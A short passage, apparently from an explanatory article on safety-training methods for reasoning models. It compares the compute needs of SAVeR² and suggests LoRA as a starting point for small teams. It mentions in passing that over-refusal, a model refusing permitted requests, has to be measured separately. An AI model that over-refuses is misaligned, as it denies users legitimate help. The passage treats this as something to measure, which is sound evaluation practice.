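Of these methods, SAVeR² requires the most resources. Sun and colleagues call the overhead of the projection itself marginal, but the method also needs a grader for every response and a supply of reasoning problems. Training the smaller models took up to 160 steps on eight H200 processors, and training R1 took 500 steps on 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

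A small team with an open reasoning model and a set of refusals can most easily start with LoRA, because it needs no other data and has worked on such models. The team would still have to measure over-refusal separately, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only for harmful answers and reasoning ability.
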